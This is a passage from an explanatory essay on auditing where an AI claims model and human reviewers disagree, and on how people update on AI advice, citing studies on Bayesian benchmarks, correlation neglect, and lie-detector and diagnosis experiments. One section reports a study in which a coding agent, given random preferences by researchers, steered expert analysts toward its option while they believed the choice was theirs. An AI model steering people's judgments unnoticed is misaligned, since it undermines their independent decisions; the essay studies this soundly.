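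The 19 percent figure probably makes the moderation model look better than it is. The researchers describe the justifiable disagreements mainly as posts that humans removed and the model would have left up, and leaving a post up is easy to justify because it only requires that no rule clearly forbids the post. The auditor might have rated many of the human removals justifiable too. It was also told which decision it was checking, and the researchers compared its verdicts with people's on only 30 cases.

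### The four-cell audit

A more direct approach is to have people judge a sample of claims again. Here, the model "flags" a claim when it recommends rejecting it, and a reviewer flags a claim by rejecting it.

1. Sort the claims into four cells: both flag, only the model flags, only the reviewer flags, and neither flags.
2. Draw a random sample from each cell and shuffle the samples together.
3. Give the claims to a panel that doesn't know what the model or the reviewer said. Each panellist applies the written policy alone before any discussion.
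4. Scale the results for each cell back up to the cell's real size.

The reviewers should have made their decisions without seeing the model's recommendations, since otherwise some of the agreement may come from reviewers deferring to the model. The panel needs each file as it stood when the reviewer decided, without later letters that reveal the outcome. It also needs claims on which the model and the reviewers agreed. A panel that saw only conflicts would know that every claim was contested, and would miss the mistakes that both make.

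For the insurer, the audit might look like this:

| | Claims | Sampled | Breaches found | Claims each one represents | Estimated breaches | Estimated sound claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 125 | 50 | 32 | 2.5 | 80 | 45 |
| Model only | 93 | 31 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 81 |
| Reviewer only | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 782 | 100 | 1 | 7.82 | 8 | 774 |

The panel found breaches in 37 of 181 claims (20 percent), but the weighted estimate is 10 percent. The panel sided with the reviewers in 27 of the 31 conflicts it judged, so when the model and the reviewers disagree, the model is usually the one that departs from the policy. The audit also suggests that they agree but are both wrong on about 53 claims.

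The estimate for the "neither" cell is imprecise because one breach in a sample of 100 is consistent with anything from almost none to about 43 in the whole cell. Even if the other estimates were exact, the reviewers' hit rate could therefore be anywhere from 59 to 87 percent. A panel that wrongly judged 2 percent of sound claims to be breaches would also add about 15 false breaches to this cell, roughly twice the real number. Errors in the "neither" cell don't affect who is right in the conflicts.

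Google researchers carried out part of such an audit on online comments in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024). They first checked 500 of the company's human ratings against its public policy text. Two researchers judged each comment independently, and a third helped resolve disagreements. For each of the four policies, the researchers disputed at most 2 percent of the violations that raters had found. They thought 8 percent of the comments that raters had passed broke a policy, and another 15 percent were impossible to judge without more context.

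The researchers then compared the ratings with those of a language model, PaLM 2, which disagreed with the raters in 7.4 percent of 80,000 decisions. They judged 400 of these conflicts, 100 for each policy. When their results are weighted by the number of conflicts under each policy, the raters were right in about 47 percent of conflicts and the model in about 42 percent, and the rest had too little context to decide. An evaluation that treated the raters' decisions as correct would have counted every conflict as the model's mistake.

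These judges were not trained raters, though, and unlike the raters, they couldn't see the page where a comment had appeared. The paper doesn't report whether the judges knew which verdicts came from the model and which from the raters. It also doesn't separate comments that only the model flagged from those that only the raters flagged. This matters because the model flagged more comments than the raters for hate speech and harassment, and fewer for violent extremism and election misinformation.

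### Disagreement among the reviewers

Before blaming the model for its 93 conflicts with a reviewer, the insurer should find out how often two reviewers disagree with each other. If both reviewers had the hit and false-alarm rates in the example and their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 118 claims, more than the model and a reviewer do. The insurer can measure the actual rate by having two reviewers separately assess the same random sample of claims.

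Inconsistent reviewers limit how well any model can score against them, so even the perfect model scored only 93.5 percent. But a model can agree with a reviewer more often than another reviewer does, so the rate at which reviewers agree with each other is a baseline for the model's score and not a strict upper limit.

People may agree much less on disputed cases than on ordinary ones. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asked annotators to choose the better of two conflicting decisions that models had made under the policy of the social network Bluesky. The annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They preferred one model's decision in 89 percent of the conflicts between the labels "sexual" and "porn", but in 62 percent of those between "figurative" and "porn". An insurer's panel could likewise be dependable on late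 filing but little better than chance on gradual damage, so the insurer should measure agreement for each clause.

How evaluators count unsure answers can also distort the comparison. In their study of moderation criteria, discussed earlier, Zhang and colleagues let their five annotators answer "uncertain". They counted "uncertain" against a definite verdict as a disagreement when comparing annotators with one another, but dropped uncertain answers when comparing each annotator with the automated labels. Both choices are defensible, but together they make annotators seem to agree less with one another than with the automated labels.

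The size of the human group also matters. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found that the majority verdict of three people differed measurably from a single person's review, so it would be unfair to compare the model with a panel's majority but the reviewers only with each other.

### Moving the model's cut-off

The panel's verdicts don't explain why the model and the reviewers disagree. To find out, the insurer can raise the model's cut-off until it flags 125 claims, the same number as the reviewers. In the original example, both sides rank the claims in the same order of suspicion, so the model drops exactly the 93 disputed claims, which shows that the whole disagreement came from the criterion.

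This requires a score for each claim. For a language model that answers "yes" or "no", Thomas and colleagues used the probability that its next word would be "Yes". They could make the model stricter or more lenient by changing how high that probability had to be, without changing the prompt.

Now suppose the reviewers also reject 20 claims that the model would pay, perhaps because they recognise a suspicious invoice. The model and the reviewers each flag the same total as before.

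| | Both flag | Model only | Reviewer only | Neither | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 125 | 93 | 0 | 782 | 93 |
| Original, cut-off raised | 125 | 0 | 0 | 875 | 0 |
| Mixed example | 105 | 113 | 20 | 762 | 133 |
| Mixed, cut-off raised | 95 | 30 | 30 | 845 | 60 |

Raising the cut-off again removes 93 of the model's flags. In this invented case, 83 of them were on claims that the reviewers had paid, so those conflicts vanish. The other 10 were on claims that the reviewers had also rejected, and these become new conflicts. The total falls from 133 to 60, so the model's stricter criterion accounts for a little over half of the original disagreement. (Once both sides flag the same number of claims, the "model only" and "reviewer only" cells always match.)

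The remaining 60 conflicts exist because the model and the reviewers rank the claims differently. They may differ on the facts or on what the rule means, or a reviewer may have been inconsistent. If two reviewers also disagree with each other on about 60 claims, ordinary variation between reviewers may explain most of these conflicts.

The insurer can ask panellists to write down what they think happened before they say whether the clause covers it. If they agree on what happened but reach different verdicts, they disagree about what the clause means. Comparing the clauses that each side cites also helps. The two models in the Bluesky study cited similar rules when they agreed and quite different ones when they didn't. For one post, one model cited intolerance towards Christians and the other cited crude language.

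Using a single cut-off for all claims can give the wrong answer. A model that is too strict about missing receipts and too lenient about suspicious invoices might flag 125 claims from the start, and the test would then show no difference in criterion even though there are two. The insurer should repeat the test for each clause if it has enough claims.

The test also can't show whose criterion is correct. The panel can't either if the manual doesn't say how sure a reviewer must be before rejecting a claim. Panellists without a common standard of proof will each apply their own, so it may be better to ask them for probabilities as well as verdicts.

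### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a model could stand in for one of an organisation's reviewers. The test requires at least three people to label the same items, and the researchers found that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

The test leaves out one reviewer at a time. For each claim, it compares two numbers: the share of the remaining reviewers who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the reviewer left out. Then, for reviewer j:

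ρ(model, j) = share of claims on which the model's number is at least as high as reviewer j's

ρ(j) = share of claims on which reviewer j's number is at least as high as the model's

Ties count towards both. The model "wins" against reviewer j if the data show, with statistical significance, that

ρ(model, j) > ρ(j) − ε

The winning rate, ω, is the share of reviewers that the model beats, after a correction for running several tests at once. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

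The allowance ε reflects that a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The value chosen can decide the result. Suppose that, over 100 claims, the model matches the other reviewers better than Ana does on 10, Ana does better on 16, and they tie on 74. Then ρ(model, Ana) is 0.84 and ρ(Ana) is 0.90. With ε at 0.2 the model wins even though Ana did better (p is about 0.004), but with ε at 0.1 it doesn't (p is about 0.2).

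*LEXam* (2025) set a harder standard. Three legal experts graded 50 answers to law exam questions, and an ensemble of language models beat all three with ε at zero. The experts' grades differed from one another by about two points on a ten-point scale, so they were not an especially consistent benchmark.

Passing this test justifies using the model in place of another person from the same group, but it doesn't show that the model follows the policy. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, a model that always reproduces the group's majority vote gets the best possible score. If the reviewers have drifted from the policy, the top-scoring model will repeat their errors, and a model that follows the policy may fail.

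When breaches are rare, the test can also pass a useless model. If three reviewers had the insurer's usual rates and made unrelated mistakes, a model that paid every claim would have an average ρ(model) of about 0.95, compared with about 0.96 for ρ(reviewer). It would probably pass on 100 claims, even with ε at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer a correction that gives rare labels more weight, under which the model would probably fail. They also describe a version that measures both the model and ordinary annotators against a single expert. An insurer could use the person responsible for the policy's wording as that expert, and the test would then come much closer to measuring who departs from policy.

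The original test also needs the same people to label every item, but claims departments rarely arrange this. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, because even random labels can pass when people barely agree. No test of this kind can detect a bias that the people and the model share.

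### When the panel splits

Suppose five panellists vote three to two that two days of dripping is not "gradual damage". The vote is too ambiguous to record as a win for the reviewer who paid the claim. Three panellists may be certain that the clause doesn't apply and two certain that it does. Or all five may think either reading is reasonable, and have chosen one only because the form required it.

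Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest letting people mark every answer they consider reasonable. In a study of five commercial models that rated toxic comments, the model selected by the usual validation methods performed 34 percent worse than the one selected after allowing for multiple reasonable answers. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation models, labels each case "decidable" or "underdetermined" under the written policy. An insurer could let its panel mark claims as underdetermined and leave them out of both sides' error counts.

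Some of the vagueness may disappear once everyone has the full text of the policy. O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions from one Reddit community under three versions of its rules. With only the rule titles, the auditor judged the opposite decision justifiable too in 18.2 percent of cases. Short descriptions reduced this to 8.8 percent, and the full text with exceptions and examples to 7.4 percent. Before rewriting the policy, the insurer should check that the model and the panel have the whole manual.

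A policy can also be vague on purpose. O'Herlihy and Català defend Reddit's broad principles, arguing that they adapt to new situations and leave room for moderators' judgment. By contrast, *CoPE* (2025) describes the policies that large platforms write for frontline reviewers as generally black-and-white codes, meant to leave as little as possible to personal judgment. A split panel is no evidence that anyone is out of line if the insurer wants reviewers to use discretion over gradual damage, but if it wants customers with the same leak to get the same answer, the split shows that the clause has failed and needs rewriting.

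### Whether a panel only adds another opinion

The panel is partly a third party with views of its own. Experienced reviewers on it might accept the hospital patient's claim on day 34 out of habit, and the audit would then count as correct the drift it was supposed to find. The wording of the question also matters, as it did in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment. Panellists should at least cite the clause they rely on, and including someone with authority over the policy's wording would help.

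The insurer can also test the objection by giving the same claims to a second panel. If the two panels reach opposite verdicts on 40 percent of the conflicts, the sceptic is largely right about those claims, and the insurer shouldn't use the verdicts to blame anyone. If they differ on 5 percent, the verdicts are repeatable, though both panels could be misreading something in the same way.

To catch shared misreadings, the insurer can mix in claims that the people who wrote the policy have already decided. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a similar check for a language model, which must meet a minimum standard on cases that policy experts have labelled before anyone relies on its measurements. The team refreshes those cases periodically because the policy, the content and the model can all change.

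## How people weigh a recommendation that contradicts their own judgment

A reviewer who gets an unexpected flag has to decide within minutes how much it should change her mind, although an audit panel may take weeks to work out who was right about a disputed claim. She usually can't tell whether the flag is a false alarm.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists study this situation with judge-advisor experiments. A participant, the "judge", makes a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. Weight of advice measures how far the judge moved:

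weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a reviewer estimates that a flooded kitchen will cost £10,000 to repair, the model estimates £6,000, and she settles on £9,000. Her weight of advice is (9,000 − 10,000) / (6,000 − 10,000), or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the model, and 1 would mean she adopted its figure. An average of 0.25 across a department is harder to interpret, because every reviewer may have moved a quarter of the way, or a quarter of them may have adopted the model's figure while the rest ignored it.

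A low weight isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. If the reviewer's and the model's errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

best weight = (reviewer's typical error)² / [(reviewer's typical error)² + (model's typical error)²]

If she and the model are equally accurate, the best weight on the model's recommendation is 0.5. If her typical error is half the model's, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, so her 0.25 was about right. If her typical error is twice the model's, the best weight is 0.8, and she moved much too little.

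The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, so it can't show how agreement affects people. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments that also measured confidence. Advice close to a person's own estimate made them more confident even when it barely changed the estimate, and this effect shrank as the advice got further from the estimate. In another experiment, agreement raised confidence more than disagreement lowered it.

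Their summary also covers one comparison of human and algorithmic advice. Participants who heeded the advice used it about as much whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from other people. This result leaves open whether people are quicker to dismiss one source altogether, which is where algorithm aversion might show up.

### How far a flag should move a reviewer

Weight of advice needs a number from the advisor, and a model that recommends "reject" doesn't supply one. Bayes' theorem gives a benchmark for this case. It works with odds, the chance of a breach divided by the chance that the claim is sound:

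odds after the recommendation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a flag is the model's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. The hypothetical insurer's model flags 92 percent of breaches and 14 percent of sound claims, so the ratio is 0.92 / 0.14, or about 6.6.

A reviewer who has read a file and puts the chance of a breach at 30 percent has odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. If the model's evidence is independent of hers, a flag multiplies those odds by 6.6, raising them to about 2.8, or a probability of about 74 percent. If she regards a missed breach and a wrongful rejection as equally bad, she should change her decision from pay to reject.

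If the model instead clears the claim, the likelihood ratio is the share of breaches it clears divided by the share of sound claims it clears. That is 0.08 / 0.86, or about 0.09, and her estimate falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent.

This model's clearance is stronger evidence than its flag. A flag multiplies the odds of a breach by 6.6, while a clearance divides them by nearly 11. The model is strict, so it clears few breaches but flags many sound claims, which makes its flags weaker evidence. The insurer's reviewers are more lenient. They reject 80 percent of breaches and 5 percent of sound claims, so their rejections are stronger evidence than their payments. A rejection multiplies the odds of a breach by 16, and a payment divides them by less than 5.

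A reviewer who wants to reject a claim should therefore take it especially seriously when this model recommends clearing it. If she thinks there is a 70 percent chance of a breach and the model clears the claim, she should lower her estimate to about 18 percent.

The benchmark applies to her belief, but her decision also depends on her cut-off. If her cut-off is 80 percent, she could give the flag its full weight, raise her estimate from 30 to 74 percent, and still pay.

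### When the model has used the same evidence

The 74 percent figure assumes that the two bodies of evidence are independent, meaning that among breaches, and separately among sound claims, what the reviewer saw has no bearing on whether the model raises a flag. This is often unrealistic because the reviewer and the model usually start from the same file.

Imagine a reviewer who judges claims only by whether the customer has a receipt. Of the insurer's 100 breaches, 54 lack one, as do 126 of its 900 sound claims. A claim without a receipt therefore has a 54 / 180, or 30 percent, chance of being a breach. The model also looks at receipts, among other things. Its overall rates are the same as before, but its flags now divide like this:

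| | Breaches | Sound claims | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No receipt, flagged | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| No receipt, cleared | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Receipt, flagged | 42 | 36 | 54% |
| Receipt, cleared | 4 | 738 | 0.5% |

When there's no receipt, a flag should move the reviewer only from 30 percent to 36, because she had already counted much of the reason for it. A clearance should also move her less than before, to 10 percent instead of 4.

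For a claim *with* a receipt, her starting estimate is under 6 percent. If the model flags the claim, its overall rates would raise her estimate to 28 percent, but the correct figure is 54 percent. The receipt was no reason for a flag, so the flag must be based on other evidence. The model is less useful to her overall when it relies on some of the same evidence she does, but a recommendation that goes against that shared evidence can be more informative than the model's overall rates suggest.

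Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating overlapping information as if it were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models its effects mathematically. The paper defines the value of information as how much a person could reduce their expected loss by using it optimally. The benefit of AI assistance is then the value the AI adds to what the person already knows, minus a "behavioral penalty" for using the advice badly.

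In the receipt example, with both kinds of error equally bad, the accounts work out as follows:

| Who decides | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Reviewer alone, who pays every claim | 100 |
| Model alone | 134 |
| Reviewer who uses the model's advice optimally | 94 |
| Reviewer who treats its advice as independent | 140 |

The advice could save her 6 mistakes. But if she treats it as independent, she puts the chance of a breach at 74 percent whenever the model flags a claim that has no receipt, and rejects 90 sound claims. She also pays all 78 flagged claims that have a receipt, although most are breaches. Treating the advice as independent adds 46 mistakes, so she makes 40 more than she would without the advice, and more than the model would make alone.

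In Amin and colleagues' framework, whether AI advice helps depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When the overlap is low, even someone who neglects it benefits from the advice. When the overlap is intermediate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. When it is high, they find that having the AI advise the person is never the best option, and the person should decide alone or, once the AI is good enough, the AI should.

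These results apply to an idealised reviewer who never learns. MIT announced research on the same problem in November 2026. According to Sky News Arabia, it also covers a second bias, which is trusting a system more or less than its abilities justify. When the researchers applied their framework to people's answers on physics, mathematics and moral dilemmas, AI assistance improved accuracy overall, and better-calibrated trust was associated with a further gain of 2.6 percentage points. Overlap can therefore make advice harmful in principle without making it harmful in a typical task.

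The report illustrates the danger with a hypothetical radiologist who makes a wrong diagnosis and takes the AI's agreement as independent verification. When the AI disagrees, the radiologist at least has a reason to look at the scan again.

### Guessing a stranger's age

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the unknown process that turns a photograph into advice), measured how people's beliefs respond to a bare recommendation. They showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants used a slider to report the probability that the person was over 21. An on-screen assistant then gave a recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Both answers were equally likely to determine a participant's bonus, so participants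 had as much reason to be accurate in the first as in the second.

On average, beliefs moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation, but many recommendations matched what people already believed. People who were nearly sure moved most when the assistant contradicted them and barely moved when it agreed. People with intermediate beliefs moved less than the nearly sure people who were contradicted.

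Bayes' theorem, the standard benchmark, predicts a different pattern. It says independent evidence should move undecided people most, because people who are already sure have strong evidence of their own. For example, after a flag from the insurer's model, someone who had put the chance of a breach at 5 percent should raise it to about 26 percent, a rise of 21 points, while someone at 50 percent should go to about 87 percent, a rise of 37 points.

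About half the participants received details of the AI's training, its accuracy and how often it gave each recommendation to people on either side of 21. The same patterns appeared in both groups. Telling reviewers a model's hit rate and false-alarm rate is therefore unlikely to make them update as the formula prescribes.

A rule called weighted inertial updating predicted participants' answers better. It assumes that a person treats the recommendation as a claim her belief should satisfy, finds the nearest belief that satisfies it, and moves part of the way there. Suppose reviewers respond to "more likely a breach" by moving a quarter of the way to 50 percent. A reviewer at 10 percent moves to 20, one at 40 percent moves to 42.5, and one at 60 percent doesn't move because she already agrees. The first reviewer moves four times as far as the second, although both give the advice the same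 weight.

On average, people in the experiment stopped responding to "over 21" once their own estimate was above about 62 percent, and to "under 21" once it was below about 31 percent. These cutoffs varied from person to person, and only 47 percent of participants passed the researchers' test for having one.

Participants may have been right to respond most to contradiction. The assistant had judged the same photograph, so its agreement may have added little, while its disagreement could have meant that they had missed something, as with the flag on a claim that has a receipt. Kovach and colleagues considered this and found that, once they dropped the assumption of independent evidence, the Bayesian model could fit almost any pattern of intermediate beliefs. But it still implied that people who are completely certain should never change their beliefs, and some participants who had reported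 certainty did. A person who drags a slider to zero may only mean "very unlikely", but the Bayesian model still performed worse when the researchers allowed for that.

The experiment is good evidence about how people interpret terse advice on an unfamiliar task with small stakes. A claims reviewer can reread the file and may have to defend her decision, and either could make her more or less willing to change her mind.

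### Choosing a diagnosis

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues studied choices between diagnoses, which are closer to a reviewer's choice between "reject" and "pay". Their 81 participants were lay people, mostly from the researchers' networks, plus 16 who took part at an event. Each read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence. A recorded voice, presented as an AI symptom checker, then endorsed either their diagnosis or a different one, and they answered again.

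In an experiment mainly testing whether a human-sounding voice would be more persuasive than a robotic one, participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of trials when the voice contradicted them and in 1.2 percent when it agreed. The researchers found no sign that the human-sounding voice was more persuasive.

The recommendations were scripted, and the researchers, who aren't doctors, didn't treat any of the three options as correct. So we can't say whether 45.7 percent is too high or too low. The figure shows only that two or three sentences of explanation were enough to change a lay person's mind nearly half the time.

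The researchers interpret the results as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The gap between 45.7 and 1.2 percent is poor evidence for this. People have no reason to switch when told they are right, so anyone who takes advice at all will switch more often after being contradicted.

Their confidence ratings fit the interpretation better. Confidence rose when the voice agreed and barely changed when it disagreed. But the ratings after disagreement come from both people who kept their diagnosis and people who switched to a new one, so a drop in the first group could have cancelled out a rise in the second.

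### Analysts working with Claude Code

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that AI agents write the code and run the numbers while experts make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that post, with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. Each practitioner used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end an advisory programme for farms.

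Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the task's four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Analysts chose whether to measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two comparison methods to use, whether to assess all members' farms or only enrolled ones, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and analysts didn't know that its preference was random.

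Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the rates for individual decisions, which ranged from 81 percent for which farms to assess to 92 percent for how to measure productivity.

Analysts who chose an option before the agent argued for one switched 60 percent of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6 percent when it agreed with them, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. A coin flip decided whether the agent would agree, so the difference is good evidence that its argument caused the switching.

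Both options were defensible, so an analyst with only a slight preference could reasonably switch after hearing a good argument. The more worrying finding is that the agent would have argued equally well for the other option. A reviewer who hears only the case for reading "gradual damage" broadly may adopt that reading, but would have adopted the narrow one if the model's developers had written a different prompt.

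The 86 percent may not hold in ordinary work. Mediafax reports that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect, and that the study covered one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, a gap this large probably doesn't depend on small choices in the analysis.

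### Why some studies find stubbornness and others deference

Radiologists seem to behave very differently from these analysts. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists, but access to its predictions didn't improve their average performance. The radiologists frequently overrode even its confident predictions. Kovach and colleagues cite the same research as finding that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own reading.

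Part of the contrast comes from how the studies measured people's responses. The radiology researchers compared how far people moved with how far they should have moved, while the studies of diagnoses and analysts counted switches. Suppose a reviewer starts at 30 percent and should move to 74, but moves only to 55. If that changes her decision, she counts as deferring to the model in a study of switches. Measured against the benchmark, she counts as stubborn because she has moved only 25 of the 44 points. Both descriptions are accurate, so the same people could appear deferential in one study and stubborn in another.

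The radiologists also neglected the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. These two errors can partly cancel out. In the receipt example, a reviewer who thinks a flag only doubles the odds of a breach will raise her estimate from 30 to 46 percent for a claim without a receipt, and pay it. She makes 100 mistakes, as many as she would without the model and 40 fewer than if she gave the flag its full apparent weight. Training her to trust the model more, without telling her what evidence it uses, would make her decisions worse.

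The kind of task also matters. The analysts followed the agent most on questions where no calculation could prove them wrong. For the final recommendation, they could compare an estimate of the programme's effect with the cooperative board's threshold of about 3 to 4 percent. Mediafax reports that 54 percent recommended expansion when the agent favoured it and 36 percent when it didn't, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.069). Similarly, a reviewer who can check a date against a 30-day limit is better able to resist a model than one who has to decide what "gradual" means.

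But that comparison understates the agent's influence, because the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. An analyst can apply the board's threshold independently and still be applying it to a number that the agent has largely determined. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the final recommendations from the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common recommendation.

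The most confident participants in the age experiment changed their judgments the most when contradicted. One might expect the opposite, since Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a review that lists firm commitment to a belief as one factor that strengthens confirmation bias. But an extreme probability may not reflect a firm commitment. Someone can be 95 percent sure of a stranger's age after a glance and have no stake in being right, while a radiologist who is 95 percent sure has spent years learning to read scans and has her name on the report.

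Expertise doesn't seem to protect people reliably from bad advice, even though it gives them better evidence of their own and so a good reason to give advice less weight. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study in which non-specialists were especially prone to accept incorrect recommendations. Among the analysts, however, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). An article in The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. That is the opposite of what you'd expect if skill reliably protected people, though six readers are too few to say much about experts in general.

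Expertise probably helps most when it gives a reviewer specific evidence the model lacks, such as the dialysis catheter Adam Hart noticed in Henderson. An analyst's general experience doesn't settle whether to weight farms equally, so she has less basis for disputing a fluent argument.

### Committing to an answer first

Many of these experiments ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, which may change how they respond to it. A person who has already given an answer might defend it, or might take the second question as a hint to reconsider.

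In the analyst study, 60 percent of the analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed, and 94 percent kept their choice when it agreed. If the agent agreed with about half of them, they ended up with its option about 77 percent of the time. The figure for all analysts was 86 percent, so those who hadn't taken a side must have followed the agent more than 86 percent of the time. By this rough comparison, taking a side first may have made analysts slightly less likely to follow the agent. But nobody assigned analysts to take a side first, and those who did may have held stronger views.

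Making a judgment first can also make people readier to accept advice that agrees with it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing a mock AI recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more readily, when it matched their own diagnosis. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, the study of personal and moral advice, 31 of 95 participants said they chose their favourite advisor because it matched their views, based on explanations coded by language models. So people may prefer an advisor that agrees with them and still change their minds when one doesn't. Their response may also depend on whether the advice is harsh or lenient, and on their past experience with the model.

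The time people have to decide could matter as much as the order of events. In one experiment that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite, people who had 25 seconds to decide rejected incorrect AI predictions more often than people who had 10. But when pathologists estimated how much of a sample was tumour, an AI's agreement reinforced their mistakes less if they were under time pressure. More time seems to help people question an AI that wrongly contradicts them, but there's less reason to think it helps when the AI agrees with their mistakes.

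The clearest advantage of recording a reviewer's first answer is that an organisation can see when the model changed her mind. Asking her afterwards is less reliable. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the AI agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result from before language models. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices, and the listed price influenced both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, while most of the estate agents credited the property's features and their own professional judgment.

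## How the response depends on whether the model is harsher or more lenient, and on who is blamed

Most experiments on advice measure how far people move towards a recommendation, regardless of its direction. The direction may matter a great deal to a claims reviewer, because wrongly rejecting a claim hurts the customer and wrongly paying one costs the insurer money. If she overrides the model and is wrong, she may have to explain why she overrode it.

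### A lie detector that accuses people

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond when an AI judges that someone is lying or telling the truth. They had 373 members of the public each judge ten written accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident. Half the accounts were lies. Every account came with a note giving a possible motive for lying, such as getting more money from an insurer.

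Participants saw an AI lie detector's verdict on a slider and gave their own on a matching slider. The lie detector was fictional, and the researchers generated its verdicts so that 54 percent were right for one group and 89 percent for the other. They told each group the AI's accuracy rate and also varied how confident the AI appeared, using five levels.

The figures below are the average gaps between the participants' verdicts and the AI's, on a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). A positive number means that participants believed the account more than the AI did.

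| AI's confidence | Says "lie", 54% accurate | Says "lie", 89% accurate | Says "true", 54% accurate | Says "true", 89% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | +6 | +8 | +6 | +8 |
| Poorly confident | +16 | +12 | 0 | +5 |
| Moderately confident | +21 | +15 | −10 | −4 |
| Confident | +27 | +25 | −12 | −8 |
| Very confident | +40 | +26 | −23 | −15 |

People's judgments tended to differ more from the accurate AI's when the AI was more confident, especially when it predicted that someone was lying. The researchers had expected people to stay closest to the AI when it was confident.

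The gap grows whenever people's answers vary less than the AI's verdicts, so a wider gap doesn't mean that a confident accusation had less influence than a hesitant one. Someone who answered 55 every time would be 10 points away from an AI verdict of 45 and 50 points away from a verdict of 5. In both groups, people believed an account less when the AI's accusation was more confident. Adding the gaps to the AI's average verdicts suggests that participants' answers fell from roughly 53 after the most hesitant accusations to 31 after the most confident ones with the 89 percent model, and from roughly 51 to 45 with the 54 percent model.

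The larger gap for accusations is also weaker evidence of resistance to harsh advice than it looks. When the 89 percent model barely leaned either way, participants' verdicts averaged about 58, so they seem to have been inclined to believe the accounts already. Relative to that starting point, the most confident accusations lowered verdicts by about 27 points and the most confident endorsements raised them by about 22. For the 54 percent model, the fall was 11 points and the rise was 16. The starting points are estimates, because nobody judged the accounts without the AI, but they suggest that people responded to accusations and endorsements to a broadly similar degree.

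Participants' resistance to accusations was largely justified with the 54 percent model but not with the 89 percent model. Since half the accounts were lies, an account that the 54 percent model called a lie still had a 46 percent chance of being true. Participants ended up between about 43 and 51, which is close to right. An account that the 89 percent model called a lie had only an 11 percent chance of being true, and participants trusted these accounts far too much. That model's scores separated truths from lies with an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 for the participants it advised.

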